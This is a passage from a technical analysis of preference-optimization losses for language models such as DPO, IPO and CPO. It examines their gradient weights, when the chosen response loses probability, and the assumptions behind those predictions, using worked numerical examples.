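where the angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. As long as d is positive, it affects the size of this change but not its sign. If DPO would lower the chosen response's probability, then so would IPO, R-DPO and any pure-margin loss that someone invents next year. This matters for Raheja and Pochhi's advice to use IPO against likelihood displacement. In its original form, IPO cannot turn a downward step for a pair into an upward one while the margin is below its target. It can only stop sooner.

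When training on a single pair with very small steps, the result holds for the whole run as well as for one step. Each pure-margin loss moves the parameters along the same curve, at its own speed, as long as its weight stays positive. IPO stops when the margin reaches its target, while DPO keeps moving along the curve more and more slowly.

*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) shows that a form of reinforcement learning also belongs to this group. When the algorithm compares two solutions to a problem, its update points along the difference of their gradients, as a preference loss's does. The coefficient on that difference is the gap between the two rewards in reinforcement learning, and a logistic factor like DPO's in the preference loss. Building on this comparison, the paper proposes a preference loss whose coefficient takes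 the reward gap into account.

The most important limit of this result is that real training steps use batches of pairs. Each loss distributes its weight over the pairs differently, so the summed updates can point in different directions. Suppose a batch has two pairs, with margins of 0 and 20. DPO gives them weights of 0.05 and 0.012, so it widens both margins, but mainly the first. IPO gives them weights of 10 and −30, so it widens the first margin and, more strongly, narrows the second. Over a whole dataset, two pure-margin losses can therefore produce different models, even though their updates point in the same direction for every individual pair on which both weights are positive.

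Differences in step length often matter less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer that rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant changes the steps very little.

The result also doesn't extend to losses with unequal weights. DPO and CPO combine the gradients ∇z_w and ∇z_l in different proportions, so their overall updates generally point in different directions, and one may raise the likelihood of a chosen response while the other lowers it. When Chen and colleagues write that different objectives share the same update directions, they mean the two separate gradients.

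### Losses that are hard to place

Yuan and colleagues fit KTO into their general margin form, while Chen and colleagues list it as disentangled. Both are right, because the margin form includes every loss with separate terms for the two responses. If f simply returns its input, the form reduces to one function of z_w plus another of z_l, and f′ is constant, so the two weights are not linked. Yuan and colleagues also note that KTO and SPPO deal with the two responses separately. The second-derivative test is a more reliable way to classify KTO than the shape of the formula, and it puts KTO with the disentangled losses, provided that training treats the reference point k as a constant.

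The weights also depend on the version of KTO. Chen and colleagues leave out β and the reference point. Without β, a chosen response whose log-probability has fallen by 10 keeps only 0.02 per cent of its starting weight, compared with 79 per cent when β is 0.1. Both versions belong to the same class, but a developer would expect them to behave quite differently.

SPPO's ratio depends on whether its formula includes the reference model. Yuan and colleagues leave it out, writing the loss as (z_w − 1/β)² + (z_l + 1/β)². Log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio in this version is always above 1 (as long as the rejected weight is positive), and they conclude that SPPO favours the chosen response more than DPO does. If 1/β is 1,000 and both log-probabilities are −100, the ratio is 1.22. But the version in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, measures both log-probabilities relative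 to the reference model. According to the library's documentation page *DPO Trainer*, SPPO pushes the chosen response's reward towards 1/2 and the rejected one's towards −1/2, where the reward is β times the change in log-probability from the reference model. In this version, the weights start out equal. While both remain positive, the ratio rises above 1 only if Δ_w + Δ_l is negative, meaning that the two responses' combined log-probability has fallen.

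A loss's class can also depend on how software implements it. The original IPO is a pure-margin loss, and Yuan and colleagues list it that way in their table of formulas. But they group it with SimPO in their discussion, because Hugging Face's TRL library divided IPO's log-probabilities by the number of tokens when they ran their experiments. An older version of the *TRL documentation* confirms that the library averaged over tokens for IPO but summed for DPO. Yuan and colleagues report that IPO's inventors later recommended averaging.

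Averaging changes IPO's ratio from 1 to n_l/n_w, so the equal-direction result no longer applies when the lengths differ. It also makes the target much harder to reach, because with β at 0.1 the target is now 5 per token. If the chosen response's log-probability stays fixed, a 200-token rejected response has to lose 1,000 in log-probability before the weights change sign, compared with 5 in the original version. Two developers who both report using IPO may therefore have trained with very different losses. The same can happen with DPO, since Hugging Face also offers a length-normalized version.

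Sometimes a developer can change a loss's class without changing its formula. Setting λ to 0 turns CPO into a pure-margin loss, and at 0.01 its initial ratio is only 1.2, compared with 21 when λ is 1. If a library averages the chosen-likelihood term over a 100-token response, the effect is the same as reducing λ from 1 to 0.01. TRL also lets users add several losses together. One recipe in its documentation gives DPO a coefficient of 0.8, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response 1.0, and BCO, which classifies each response separately, 0.2. The combination would be a pure-margin loss with all the weight on DPO and disentangled with all of it on BCO, but the recipe itself is entangled, with a ratio above 1. Classifying a loss therefore requires knowing its settings and implementation. These aren't enough for a loss that divides by length, because its ratio varies from pair to pair.

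The last group of losses does not fit the definition of the weights because these losses weight tokens within a response differently. *GAW-PO* (2026) replaces the rejected response's log-probability in DPO with a weighted sum over its tokens, so that training mainly penalizes the tokens responsible for the rejection. Two rejected responses can then have the same z_l but different losses. Chen and colleagues deal with a similar method, TI-DPO, by redefining z_w and z_l as weighted sums. TI-DPO then has the same two weights as DPO, and their table marks both losses as having equal weights on chosen and rejected responses. But the weights now multiply different gradients, so TI-DPO may raise the probability of a chosen response when DPO would lower it.

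## Gradients in probabilities and gradients in parameters

DPO gives the chosen and rejected responses equal weights for every pair at every step. Yet several papers report that DPO pushes the rejected response down much harder than it pushes the chosen one up, and Raheja and Pochhi use this claim in their survey to explain likelihood displacement. The two claims seem contradictory because they rest on derivatives of the loss with respect to different variables.

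### The argument that DPO is imbalanced

The argument goes back to Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They divided each response's probability by its probability under the reference model, calling the result x₁ for the chosen response and x₂ for the rejected one. The DPO loss for a pair is then −log(x₁^β/(x₁^β + x₂^β)), and its derivatives are

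∂L/∂x₁ = −β·x₂^β / (x₁(x₁^β + x₂^β)) and ∂L/∂x₂ = β·x₂^(β−1) / (x₁^β + x₂^β).

The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂/x₁ times the size of the derivative with respect to x₂. Training should raise x₁ above 1 and bring x₂ below 1, so this ratio should drop below 1. Feng and colleagues, who ran no experiments, concluded that DPO teaches a model what to avoid far more than what to produce. They also drew the derivatives as a field of arrows over the two probabilities. They argued that because the arrows differ from region to region, the result of DPO depends heavily on the model's probabilities after supervised fine-tuning.

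The ratio x₂/x₁ equals e^(−m), where m is the margin. At a margin of 20, the rejected response's derivative is almost 500 million times as large as the chosen one's.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the reference model and differentiates DPO's loss with respect to the probabilities π_w and π_l. The ratio of the chosen derivative to the rejected one, in magnitude, is then π_l/π_w. The paper defines a loss as balanced if the two derivatives cancel on average. It says DPO is sensitive to noisy data and to shifts between the training data and the model's own output because its loss is not balanced.

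They contrast DPO with the loss for training a separate reward model, which they count as balanced. But they differentiate that loss with respect to the rewards, not the probabilities. DPO is balanced in the same way when differentiated with respect to its own implicit rewards.

Two other papers start from the gradient in the parameters but reach a similar conclusion. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) writes the gradient of the rejected log-probability as ∇π_l/π_l. It infers that this gradient becomes extremely large as π_l approaches zero, which lowers the probability of chosen responses that share tokens with the rejected ones. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) infers from the same expression that DPO makes larger updates for responses that are already improbable.

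### Why the factor cancels

The expression ∇π_l/π_l is correct, but its numerator shrinks along with its denominator. Since z_l is the logarithm of π_l, the chain rule gives ∇π_l = π_l·∇z_l. The rejected response's contribution to the parameter gradient is therefore

(∂L/∂π_l)·∇π_l = (d_l/π_l)·(π_l·∇z_l) = d_l·∇z_l.

When a response is very improbable, the loss is very sensitive to its probability, but changing the parameters changes that probability very little, and the two effects cancel exactly.

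Suppose each response is a single token, with probability 0.2 for the chosen one and 0.01 for the rejected one, and DPO with β at 0.1 is about to take its first step. Both weights are 0.05. The derivative of the loss is −0.05/0.2 = −0.25 with respect to the chosen probability and 0.05/0.01 = 5 with respect to the rejected one, a factor of 20. To get the parameter gradient, we multiply these by 0.2·∇z_w and 0.01·∇z_l, which leaves −0.05·∇z_w and 0.05·∇z_l. (The ratio in Feng and colleagues' version would be 1 here, because neither probability has yet moved from the reference, so even the two probability-based measures disagree.)

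A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. To see what such a step does, suppose training could adjust the logits directly. The derivative of a token's log-probability is 1 − p with respect to its own logit, where p is the token's probability, and −p_v with respect to the logit of any other token v. When we subtract the rejected token's gradient from the chosen token's, ∇z_w − ∇z_l, the probabilities cancel, leaving +1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected token and 0 for the rest of the vocabulary.

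Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, reached nearly the same result for longer responses. Their result applies at positions where the two tokens differ but the model's predictions are similar, and they note that DPO's gradient stays finite there. Ma and colleagues' own paper also includes a theorem in which DPO moves the scores of the two responses by equal and opposite amounts.

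The table shows the effect of raising the chosen logit by 0.01 and lowering the rejected logit by 0.01 when the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other tokens.

| Quantity | Chosen (0.2) | Rejected (0.01) | Which is larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Derivative of the loss with respect to the probability | −0.25 | 5 | Rejected, 20 times |
| Derivative of the loss with respect to the log-probability | −0.05 | 0.05 | Equal |
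| Length of the log-probability's gradient in the logits | 0.80 | 1.01 | Rejected, 1.3 times |
| Change in log-probability | +0.0081 | −0.0119 | Rejected, 1.5 times |
| Change in probability | +0.0016 | −0.00012 | Chosen, 14 times |

In this example, the last row shows the chosen probability changing 14 times as much as the rejected one. This contradicts the usual reading of the first row, stated by Feng and colleagues, that DPO decreases the rejected probability faster than it increases the chosen one. A derivative with respect to a probability measures how sensitive the loss is to that probability. It would also give the probability's rate of change if training could adjust the two probabilities directly, as the field of arrows assumes, but training adjusts parameters. Ma and colleagues derive a formula for the actual change, in which the change in a response's probability is proportional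 to the probability itself.

The same proportionality explains a result in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), which finds that when the two responses are similar, a DPO step can reduce the chosen response's probability by more than the rejected one's. For example, say the chosen response starts with probability 0.2 and the rejected one with 0.01. If the chosen log-probability falls by 0.1 and the rejected one by 0.2, the margin widens, but the chosen response loses about 0.019 of probability and the rejected one about 0.0018.

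### The asymmetry that survives

Equal weights do not guarantee equal pushes, because the gradients they multiply can differ in length. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the exact expression for a token of probability p. In the logits, the gradient of its log-probability has length

√((1 − p)² + Σp_v²),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p, so their squares add up to at most (1 − p)². The length therefore lies between 1 − p and √2·(1 − p), and it can never exceed √2.

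A token the model was almost certain to produce has almost no gradient, while a very unlikely token has a gradient of length between about 1 and 1.4. Reducing the unlikely token's probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion hardly changes this length. In the example above, the rejected token's gradient is 1.26 times as long as the chosen one's. If a single other token held all the remaining probability, the ratio would be 1.14.

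This pattern carries over from the logits to the parameters, at least roughly. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved that if each layer of the network stretches or shrinks gradients only within fixed limits, the gradient at every layer lies between two constant multiples of 1 − p. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles with GRPO and found that the length of the full parameter gradient was roughly proportional to 1 − p. When they updated only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the likely tokens' probabilities changed more than when they updated only the tokens above 0.75. These experiments used reinforcement learning, but DPO's gradient is built from the same token gradients. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) also relies on this relationship, using the length of the logit gradient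 in place of the length of the full parameter gradient, which takes more compute to calculate.

The difference can be substantial over a whole response. If the chosen and rejected responses each have 100 tokens, and the model gives each chosen token a probability of 0.9 and each rejected token 0.5, the rejected response's gradient in the logits is between 3.5 and 7 times as long as the chosen one's. The factor in Ma and colleagues' analysis is the chosen response's probability divided by the rejected one's, which is about 3 × 10²⁵ here.

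Rejected responses can have larger gradients than chosen ones. Mouiche and Bahi found that DPO disproportionately suppressed already improbable outputs in Pythia-410M, even though they write its gradient with a single shared factor. But the larger gradient tends to belong to whichever response is less predictable to the model, and nothing in the DPO loss makes that the rejected one. If a person or a stronger model wrote the chosen response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one, the chosen response may well have the larger gradient.

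### Why the proposed remedies still change training

Several papers propose losses to correct the imbalance, and most report better results than DPO. These results don't show that the diagnosis was right, because the new losses also change the weight ratio.

InfoPO has the loss −log π_w + π_l/π_l^ref, where π_l^ref is the rejected response's probability under the reference model. Its chosen weight is always 1, and its rejected weight is e^(Δ_l), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the rejected response becomes less probable. Chen and colleagues list the same weights for DIL-UKL.

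Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) proposed Bounded-DPO (BDPO) in *Rethinking DPO*. They argue that the factor 1/π_l makes DPO unstable, so they replace π_l in the loss with the mixture λ·π_l + (1 − λ)·π_l^ref, which can't fall to zero. Differentiating the loss gives a weight ratio of 1 + ((1 − λ)/λ)·e^(−Δ_l).

The table shows how the ratio changes if the rejected log-probability falls by 5 while the chosen one stays the same. It includes AdaDPO, which multiplies the chosen response's term in the loss by an adaptive coefficient.

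| Loss | Weight ratio at the start | After the rejected response falls by 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| InfoPO | 1 | 148 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 149 |
| AdaDPO, exact form | 1 | 148 |
| AdaDPO as trained, 100-token responses | 1 | 1.05 |

InfoPO and BDPO protect the chosen response by reducing the rejected weight relative to the chosen one. DPO's rejected weight never exceeds β, so its parameter gradient has no explosion for them to remove.

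BDPO also guarantees that the chosen probability can't fall below 1 − λ times its starting value if training on a single pair starts from the reference model and the loss never rises. With λ at 0.5, the probability can at most halve, which lowers the log-probability by 0.69. The guarantee doesn't cover training on batches of many pairs, where the loss for one pair can rise while the average falls.

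Cho and colleagues report an experiment that counts against their own explanation. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1 per cent of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. Adding a chosen-likelihood term to DPO raised the chosen log-probability. They point out that this term doesn't change the derivative with respect to π_l, so the factor 1/π_l can't explain the difference between the two runs, but the weight ratio can. Their other criticism of DPO, that its loss can reach its minimum without raising the chosen probability, holds whichever variable the loss is differentiated with respect to.

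Benchmark gains over DPO range from small to large. BDPO scored 27.2 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, against 25.3 for DPO. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the scores were 74.3 and 72.7, from one run each. With Llama-3-8B, InfoPO reached 49.1 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, against 38.7 for DPO. With Mistral-7B, InfoPO reached 32.1 per cent against DPO's 21.8, but CPO, which keeps the factor 1/π_l, reached 33.1.

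Ma and colleagues' remedy, Balanced-DPO, multiplies the chosen term in the loss by z_l/(z_w + z_l) and the rejected term by z_w/(z_w + z_l). If the log-probabilities are −100 and −130, the weight ratio at the start of training is 1.3, but balancing the derivatives with respect to the probabilities would require a ratio of about 10¹³. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a safety dataset, Balanced-DPO improved the helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78 and the harm score (lower is better) from −1.94 to −4.13. A simpler variant that adjusted the ratio in both directions did best on synthetic data, but on the language model it was unstable and slightly worse than DPO.

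*AdaDPO* gives the best reply to the cancellation argument. It concedes that DPO is balanced in log-probabilities but defends balance in probabilities as a goal in its own right. As the model becomes confident, the derivative with respect to the chosen probability shrinks, and the paper argues that continuing to reinforce good responses then requires a larger weight on the chosen response. *SGDPO* (2025) also aims to increase the chosen response's share of the gradient, by adding a guiding term.

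This is a coherent reason to choose a weight ratio above 1, but the experiments don't test exact balance. AdaDPO computes its coefficient from per-token averages and caps the ratio at 2. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, it beat DPO in 13 of 16 combinations of learning rate and β after correction for answer length, and in 9 of 16 without the correction. Raising the cap allows the loss to come closer to exact balance, but in a separate comparison the length-corrected win rate fell from 44.2 per cent with a cap of 2 to 38.4 with a cap of 5 and 34.9 with a cap of 10. A moderately larger chosen weight therefore seems to help, but full balance in probabilities probably does not.

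### Which gradient a classification should use

For any loss, the ratio of the two derivatives with respect to the probabilities is the weight ratio multiplied by π_l/π_w. Only the weight ratio comes from the loss. The factor π_l/π_w depends on the pair and the current model, so it is the same for DPO, IPO, CPO and every other loss.

With probabilities of 0.2 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one, the combined ratio is 0.05 for DPO and 1.2 for CPO (with β at 0.1 and λ at 1), so CPO looks almost balanced. If we swap the probabilities, the ratios become 20 and about 370, and both losses seem to favour the chosen response heavily. The weight ratio stays at 1 for DPO and changes only from 24 to 18 for CPO. A classification based on derivatives with respect to probabilities would therefore put DPO in different classes for different pairs.

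Whether a loss is balanced therefore depends on which variable we use. DPO is balanced in log-probabilities but generally not in probabilities, and the reverse is true of the exact form of AdaDPO. We should classify losses by their weights because the weights isolate what the loss contributes to the parameter update. The weights don't include the lengths of the two gradients or the angle between them, which also help determine whether the chosen response gains or loses probability.

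## When the chosen response loses probability

We can use the two weights, the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them to calculate how far each log-probability moves in one small training step.

### The effect of one step

A step of size η on a single pair changes the parameters by η(d_w·∇z_w − d_l·∇z_l). For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters. This gives

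change in z_w ≈ η(d_w·‖∇z_w‖² − d_l·⟨∇z_w, ∇z_l⟩)

change in z_l ≈ η(d_w·⟨∇z_w, ∇z_l⟩ − d_l·‖∇z_l‖²).

Each line combines the effect of the response's own push with a cross term, which is the side effect of pushing the other response. A response's own push always moves it in the intended direction, because a squared length is never negative. If the inner product is positive, each cross term opposes that movement. Pushing the rejected response down also pushes the chosen one down, and pushing the chosen response up also pushes the rejected one up.

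Yuan and colleagues derived these equations for margin-based losses. Chen and colleagues derived them for any loss with a chosen and a rejected weight, treating training as a continuous flow instead of a series of steps.

Suppose that for one pair the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 1.5, and the gradient overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.8. Their inner product is 0.8 × 1 × 1.5 = 1.2. DPO with β = 0.1 starts with both weights at 0.05. With a step size of 1, the chosen log-probability changes by 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 × 1.2 = −0.01, and the rejected one changes by 0.05 × 1.2 − 0.05 × 2.25 = −0.0525. The margin widens by 0.0425 and the loss falls, but the chosen response becomes less probable.

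*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for DPO in terms of probabilities, and the changes have the same signs.

### Three cases for DPO

DPO weights the chosen and rejected gradients equally, so whether each response's probability rises or falls depends only on how the gradients' inner product compares with their two squared lengths. Yuan and colleagues distinguish three cases.

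| Inner product of the two gradients | Chosen response | Rejected response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller than both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than ‖∇z_w‖², smaller than ‖∇z_l‖² | Falls | Falls |
| Larger than ‖∇z_l‖², smaller than ‖∇z_w‖² | Rises | Rises |

A fourth case, in which the chosen response loses probability and the rejected one gains it, is impossible because a small DPO step never narrows the margin between them.

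The middle row requires the rejected gradient to be longer than the chosen one and the overlap to exceed the chosen length divided by the rejected length. In the example, this threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, and the overlap of 0.8 is above it.

According to Jian and colleagues, a small DPO step cannot lower the chosen response's probability when the chosen gradient is longer, and it cannot raise the rejected response's probability when the rejected gradient is longer. Their training method adds a penalty whenever the rejected gradient is longer. The longer gradient tends to belong to the response that is less predictable to the model, so DPO mainly risks lowering the probability of chosen responses that are more predictable than the rejected responses they are paired with.

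### The disentanglement band

For a loss with unequal weights, Yuan and colleagues give a more general condition. The chosen response rises and the rejected one falls if the inner product is smaller than both (d_w/d_l)·‖∇z_w‖² and (d_l/d_w)·‖∇z_l‖². Chen and colleagues in effect solve the same inequalities for the weight ratio. Writing ρ for the overlap, and assuming that it is positive, they find that the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise when

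ρ·‖∇z_l‖/‖∇z_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ)·‖∇z_l‖/‖∇z_w‖.

They call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses lose probability below the band and gain probability above it. The loss determines the quantity compared with the band's edges, while the response pair and the current model determine the edges.

In the example, the band runs from 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to 1.5/0.8 = 1.875. The table keeps the rejected weight at 0.05 and varies the chosen weight, again for a step size of 1.

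| Weight ratio | Position | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (DPO) | Below the band | −0.0100 | −0.0525 | +0.0425 |
| 1.4 | Inside | +0.0100 | −0.0285 | +0.0385 |
| 1.5 | Center | +0.0150 | −0.0225 | +0.0375 |
| 3 | Above | +0.0900 | +0.0675 | +0.0225 |
| 21 (CPO, λ = 1) | Far above | +0.9900 | +1.1475 | −0.1575 |

DPO widens the margin most in this comparison, even though it is the only setting that lowers the probability of the chosen response. Part of the extra margin comes from letting the probabilities of both responses fall.

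The center of the band is the ratio of the two gradient lengths, ‖∇z_l‖/‖∇z_w‖, which is 1.5 here. At that ratio the two pushes are equally strong, because the response with the longer gradient gets a proportionally smaller weight. Chen and colleagues recommend aiming for the center because the ratio fluctuates from step to step and pair to pair, and the center leaves the same proportional margin on both sides. In the example, the ratio could rise or fall by a factor of 1.25 before leaving the band. Yuan and colleagues had suggested Normalized Preference Optimization, which divides each gradient by its own length and so gives the same ratio.

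The ratio of the band's upper edge to its lower edge is 1/ρ², so its relative width depends only on the overlap. The upper edge is 4 times the lower one at an overlap of 0.5, 1.56 times at 0.8, 1.11 times at 0.95 and 1.02 times at 0.99. When the gradients point in exactly the same direction, any step that raises the probability of one response also raises that of the other, and the best a loss can do is balance the pushes so that neither probability changes.

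If the overlap is zero or negative, any positive weights raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's. The cross terms vanish when the overlap is zero and help when it is negative, because lowering the rejected response then also raises the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues note that a negative cosine always satisfies their condition. Chen and colleagues concentrate on positive overlaps because these are typical in fine-tuning. They are typical because of the pairs and the model rather than the loss.

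### Which losses can reach the band

DPO's ratio is always 1, so if the lower edge of a pair's band is above 1, DPO stays below the band as long as the gradients' lengths and overlap don't change. The same is true of IPO and R-DPO while their weights remain positive. SimPO's ratio is the rejected response's length in tokens divided by the chosen response's, so it would fall inside the example's band only if the rejected response were between 1.2 and 1.875 times as long as the chosen one. CPO can reach the band with a suitable λ, which would have to be between 0.01 and 0.044 if β is 0.1 and the two responses are equally probable.

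DIL-BCE also starts with a ratio of 1, so its first step lowers the chosen response's probability in the example, just as DPO's does. But its rejected weight shrinks as the rejected response becomes less probable. If the gradients stayed fixed, the ratio would reach 1.2 once the rejected log-probability had fallen by about 0.3 and the chosen one by about 0.03, and the chosen response's probability would start to rise again. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues add that training may enter the band only after an early stage.

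Once DIL-BCE's ratio is inside a fixed band, it can't leave. At the lower edge, the chosen response's probability is stationary and the rejected response's is falling, which reduces the rejected weight and raises the ratio. At the upper edge, the rejected response's probability is stationary and the chosen response's is rising, which reduces the chosen weight and lowers the ratio.

Disentangled weights alone do not guarantee that the ratio stays in the band. DIL-LSIF's chosen weight grows as the chosen response becomes more probable, so at the upper edge its ratio keeps rising and leaves the band. For the ratio to correct itself, the chosen weight should shrink as the chosen response becomes more probable, and the rejected weight should shrink as the rejected response becomes less probable. In real training the gradients change, so the band also moves, and even a self-correcting ratio may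 fail to keep up.

### Above the band, the margin can shrink

Above the band, the equations guarantee only that both log-probabilities rise. Chen and colleagues also say that the chosen one rises faster, but in the example, CPO with λ at 1 raises the chosen log-probability by 0.99 and the rejected one by 1.1475, so the model's preference for the chosen response weakens.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the margin, which Chen and colleagues also derive:

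change in margin ≈ η(d_w·(‖∇z_w‖² − ⟨∇z_w, ∇z_l⟩) + d_l·(‖∇z_l‖² − ⟨∇z_w, ∇z_l⟩)).

With the example's numbers, this is proportional to 1.05 − 0.2 times the weight ratio, so the margin widens at ratios below 5.25 and shrinks above it. The usual description, in which both responses rise and the chosen one rises faster, applies only between 1.875 and 5.25. CPO's ratio is at least 11 with these settings, so CPO would narrow this pair's margin however the pair's probabilities changed, as long as the gradients stayed the same.

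The reversal can happen only if the inner product is larger than ‖∇z_w‖², which is also the condition under which DPO lowers the chosen response. So the pairs that most need a larger chosen weight are the ones where too large a weight is counterproductive. (A mirror image exists below the band. If the inner product is larger than ‖∇z_l‖² and the ratio is low enough, both responses fall and the chosen one falls faster.)

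CPO's total loss still falls in the example because the chosen-likelihood term falls by 0.99, while the term that compares the responses rises by about 0.008.

### What the argument assumes

The two equations follow from the chain rule and a Taylor expansion, and are hard to dispute as mathematics. Using them to predict the direction in which a response's probability will move during training takes four further premises:

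1. Training steps are small enough for a first-order approximation.
2. The optimizer is plain gradient descent.
3. Pairs do not affect one another.
4. The log-probability of the whole response, summed over its tokens, is the right quantity to follow.

The approximation assumes small steps, so it ignores terms proportional to η² and higher powers. These terms are small compared with each push, but they may not be small compared with the difference between the pushes. In the DPO example, the chosen response's own push is +0.05 and the cross term is −0.06, so a modest error in either could reverse the sign of the result. The prediction that CPO raises the chosen response's probability is much safer, because the corresponding values are +1.05 and −0.06.

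The first-order estimate is also likely to be too high. If training adjusted the logits directly, the estimate would overstate every rise in log-probability and understate every fall, because log-probabilities are concave functions of the logits. Yuan and colleagues concede that the approximation may be loose in cases where their conditions held but the chosen response still lost probability. Concavity would produce such cases, although it may not be the only cause.

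Even if every step is small, the gradients at the start of training don't determine the rest of the run. Jian and colleagues tracked ‖∇z_w‖² − ⟨∇z_w, ∇z_l⟩ while training a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. It started positive and later turned negative, and the chosen log-probability rose slowly and then fell. This supports the one-step equation well, but a developer who measured the gradients only before training would have predicted the wrong outcome.

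Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They use the equations to find the direction of change "rather than to predict exact trajectories", and describe the band as an instantaneous condition. They give the same explanation for a run of CPO on Mistral-7B in which both responses lost probability for short intervals, even though a correction they call reward calibration kept the ratio largely inside the band. That explanation works if the ratio left the band during those intervals. If it stayed inside, the condition should have held, so one of the other premises must have failed.

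Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. In the simple theory, DPO's weights start at β/2, so the first gradient should be proportional to β. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent and found that the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2 per cent over a twentyfold range of β. AdamW partly hid the effect of β on the size of the updates, and the effect became visible again only when β was very small.

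Adam rescales the parameters' updates by different amounts, which can change the signs of the two log-probability changes because it changes the step's direction. Rescaling every update equally would change only the step's length, which doesn't affect the signs. For example, a model with two parameters could have gradients ∇z_w = (1, 0) and ∇z_l = (1.2, 0.9), which have the same lengths and overlap as those in the running example. At a weight ratio of 1.4, plain gradient descent moves the parameters by (0.01, −0.045), which raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. Adam's first step moves every parameter by the same distance, so its direction is (1, −1). The chosen log-probability then rises by 1 unit and the rejected one by 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so both responses become more probable even though the ratio is well inside the band.

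Later Adam steps use running averages over many batches, so the distortion is probably milder in practice. Measuring the lengths and the inner product after Adam's rescaling could also let the equations account for it. Chen and colleagues, who trained with AdamW, calculate these quantities from the raw gradients. To save computation, they also use only the output layer's parameters, or the last adapter layers when they train adapters (small sets of added parameters) instead of the full model. On Mistral-7B, this shortcut gave a band with a similar width and trend to the one calculated from all trainable parameters.

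**Independent pairs.** A real training step sums the updates from a whole batch, which had 32 pairs in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The change in one chosen response includes the effect of its own update, the cross term from its rejected partner, and 62 cross terms from the other pairs' responses. Suppose the example's pair contributes −0.01 to its chosen log-probability, as before, and the 31 other pairs contribute +0.001 each on average. The total is +0.021, so the chosen response becomes more likely even though its own pair is below the band. The batch could also make a chosen response less likely when its own pair is inside the band.

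Sasaki and Sato extend this to a whole training run by holding the gradients at their starting values. The total change in the parameters is then a weighted sum of ∇z_w − ∇z_l over all the training pairs, so every pair can affect every response. Kruzhilov also notes that exact calculations for a batch require inner products between different pairs' gradients.

Some of Sasaki and Sato's measurements suggest that this interference may be limited. In models with up to nine billion parameters, more than 90 per cent of the entries in ∇z_w − ∇z_l were close to zero. In GPT-2 models, supervised fine-tuning caused 11 to 35 times as much interference between a helpfulness task and a harmlessness task as DPO did. But these results concern margins, and two pairs could leave each other's margins unchanged while still changing the probabilities of each other's chosen responses. This is because the contributions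 of tokens that a pair's two responses share largely cancel in ∇z_w − ∇z_l but remain in ∇z_w, which determines what happens to the chosen response alone.

The equations also apply to a batch's mean log-probabilities if all pairs in the batch have the same two weights, with the gradients of those means replacing the individual gradients. DPO meets this condition at its first step, when every weight is β/2, but the weights diverge as the margins spread out. Chen and colleagues' sample code also uses the gradients of batch means. A band calculated this way describes the average pair in the batch, and individual pairs may be on either side of it.

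The log-probability z_w is a sum over tokens, so its gradient is too. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the inner product of their gradients is a sum of 10,000 inner products, each between a chosen token's gradient and a rejected token's gradient. A few large terms may determine the total, so Yuan and colleagues examine inner products between tokens as well as between whole responses. They also suggest Sparse Preference Optimization, which leaves some tokens out of the loss.

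A response's total log-probability can also rise while its most important token becomes less likely. If 99 tokens of a correct answer each gain 0.05 in log-probability and the token containing the result loses 4, z_w rises by about 1. Under the equations this is a success, even though the model has become about 55 times less likely to produce the right result at that point.

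## What the training pairs and the model contribute

Yuan and colleagues saw the chosen and rejected log-probabilities move together in two DPO runs that used the same summaries and settings but different models. Both log-probabilities tended to rise in Mistral-7B and fall in Llama-3-8B. DPO gives the two responses equal weights in both models, so the weights cannot explain the difference.

The lower edge of the disentanglement band, ρ·‖∇z_l‖/‖∇z_w‖, depends on the training pair and the model. In these experiments the overlap ρ was roughly between 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.85, DPO lowers the probability of both responses if the rejected gradient is more than 1.18 times as long as the chosen one, and raises both if the chosen gradient is more than 1.18 times as long as the rejected one.

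### Different tokens and shared tokens

To find out why the overlap is so high, Yuan and colleagues started with the simplest possible pair, in which each response is a single token. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation h, and its last layer turns h into a logit for every token. Suppose that training adjusts only the last layer, and that the model spreads its probability evenly over M candidate tokens, including the chosen and rejected ones. Then

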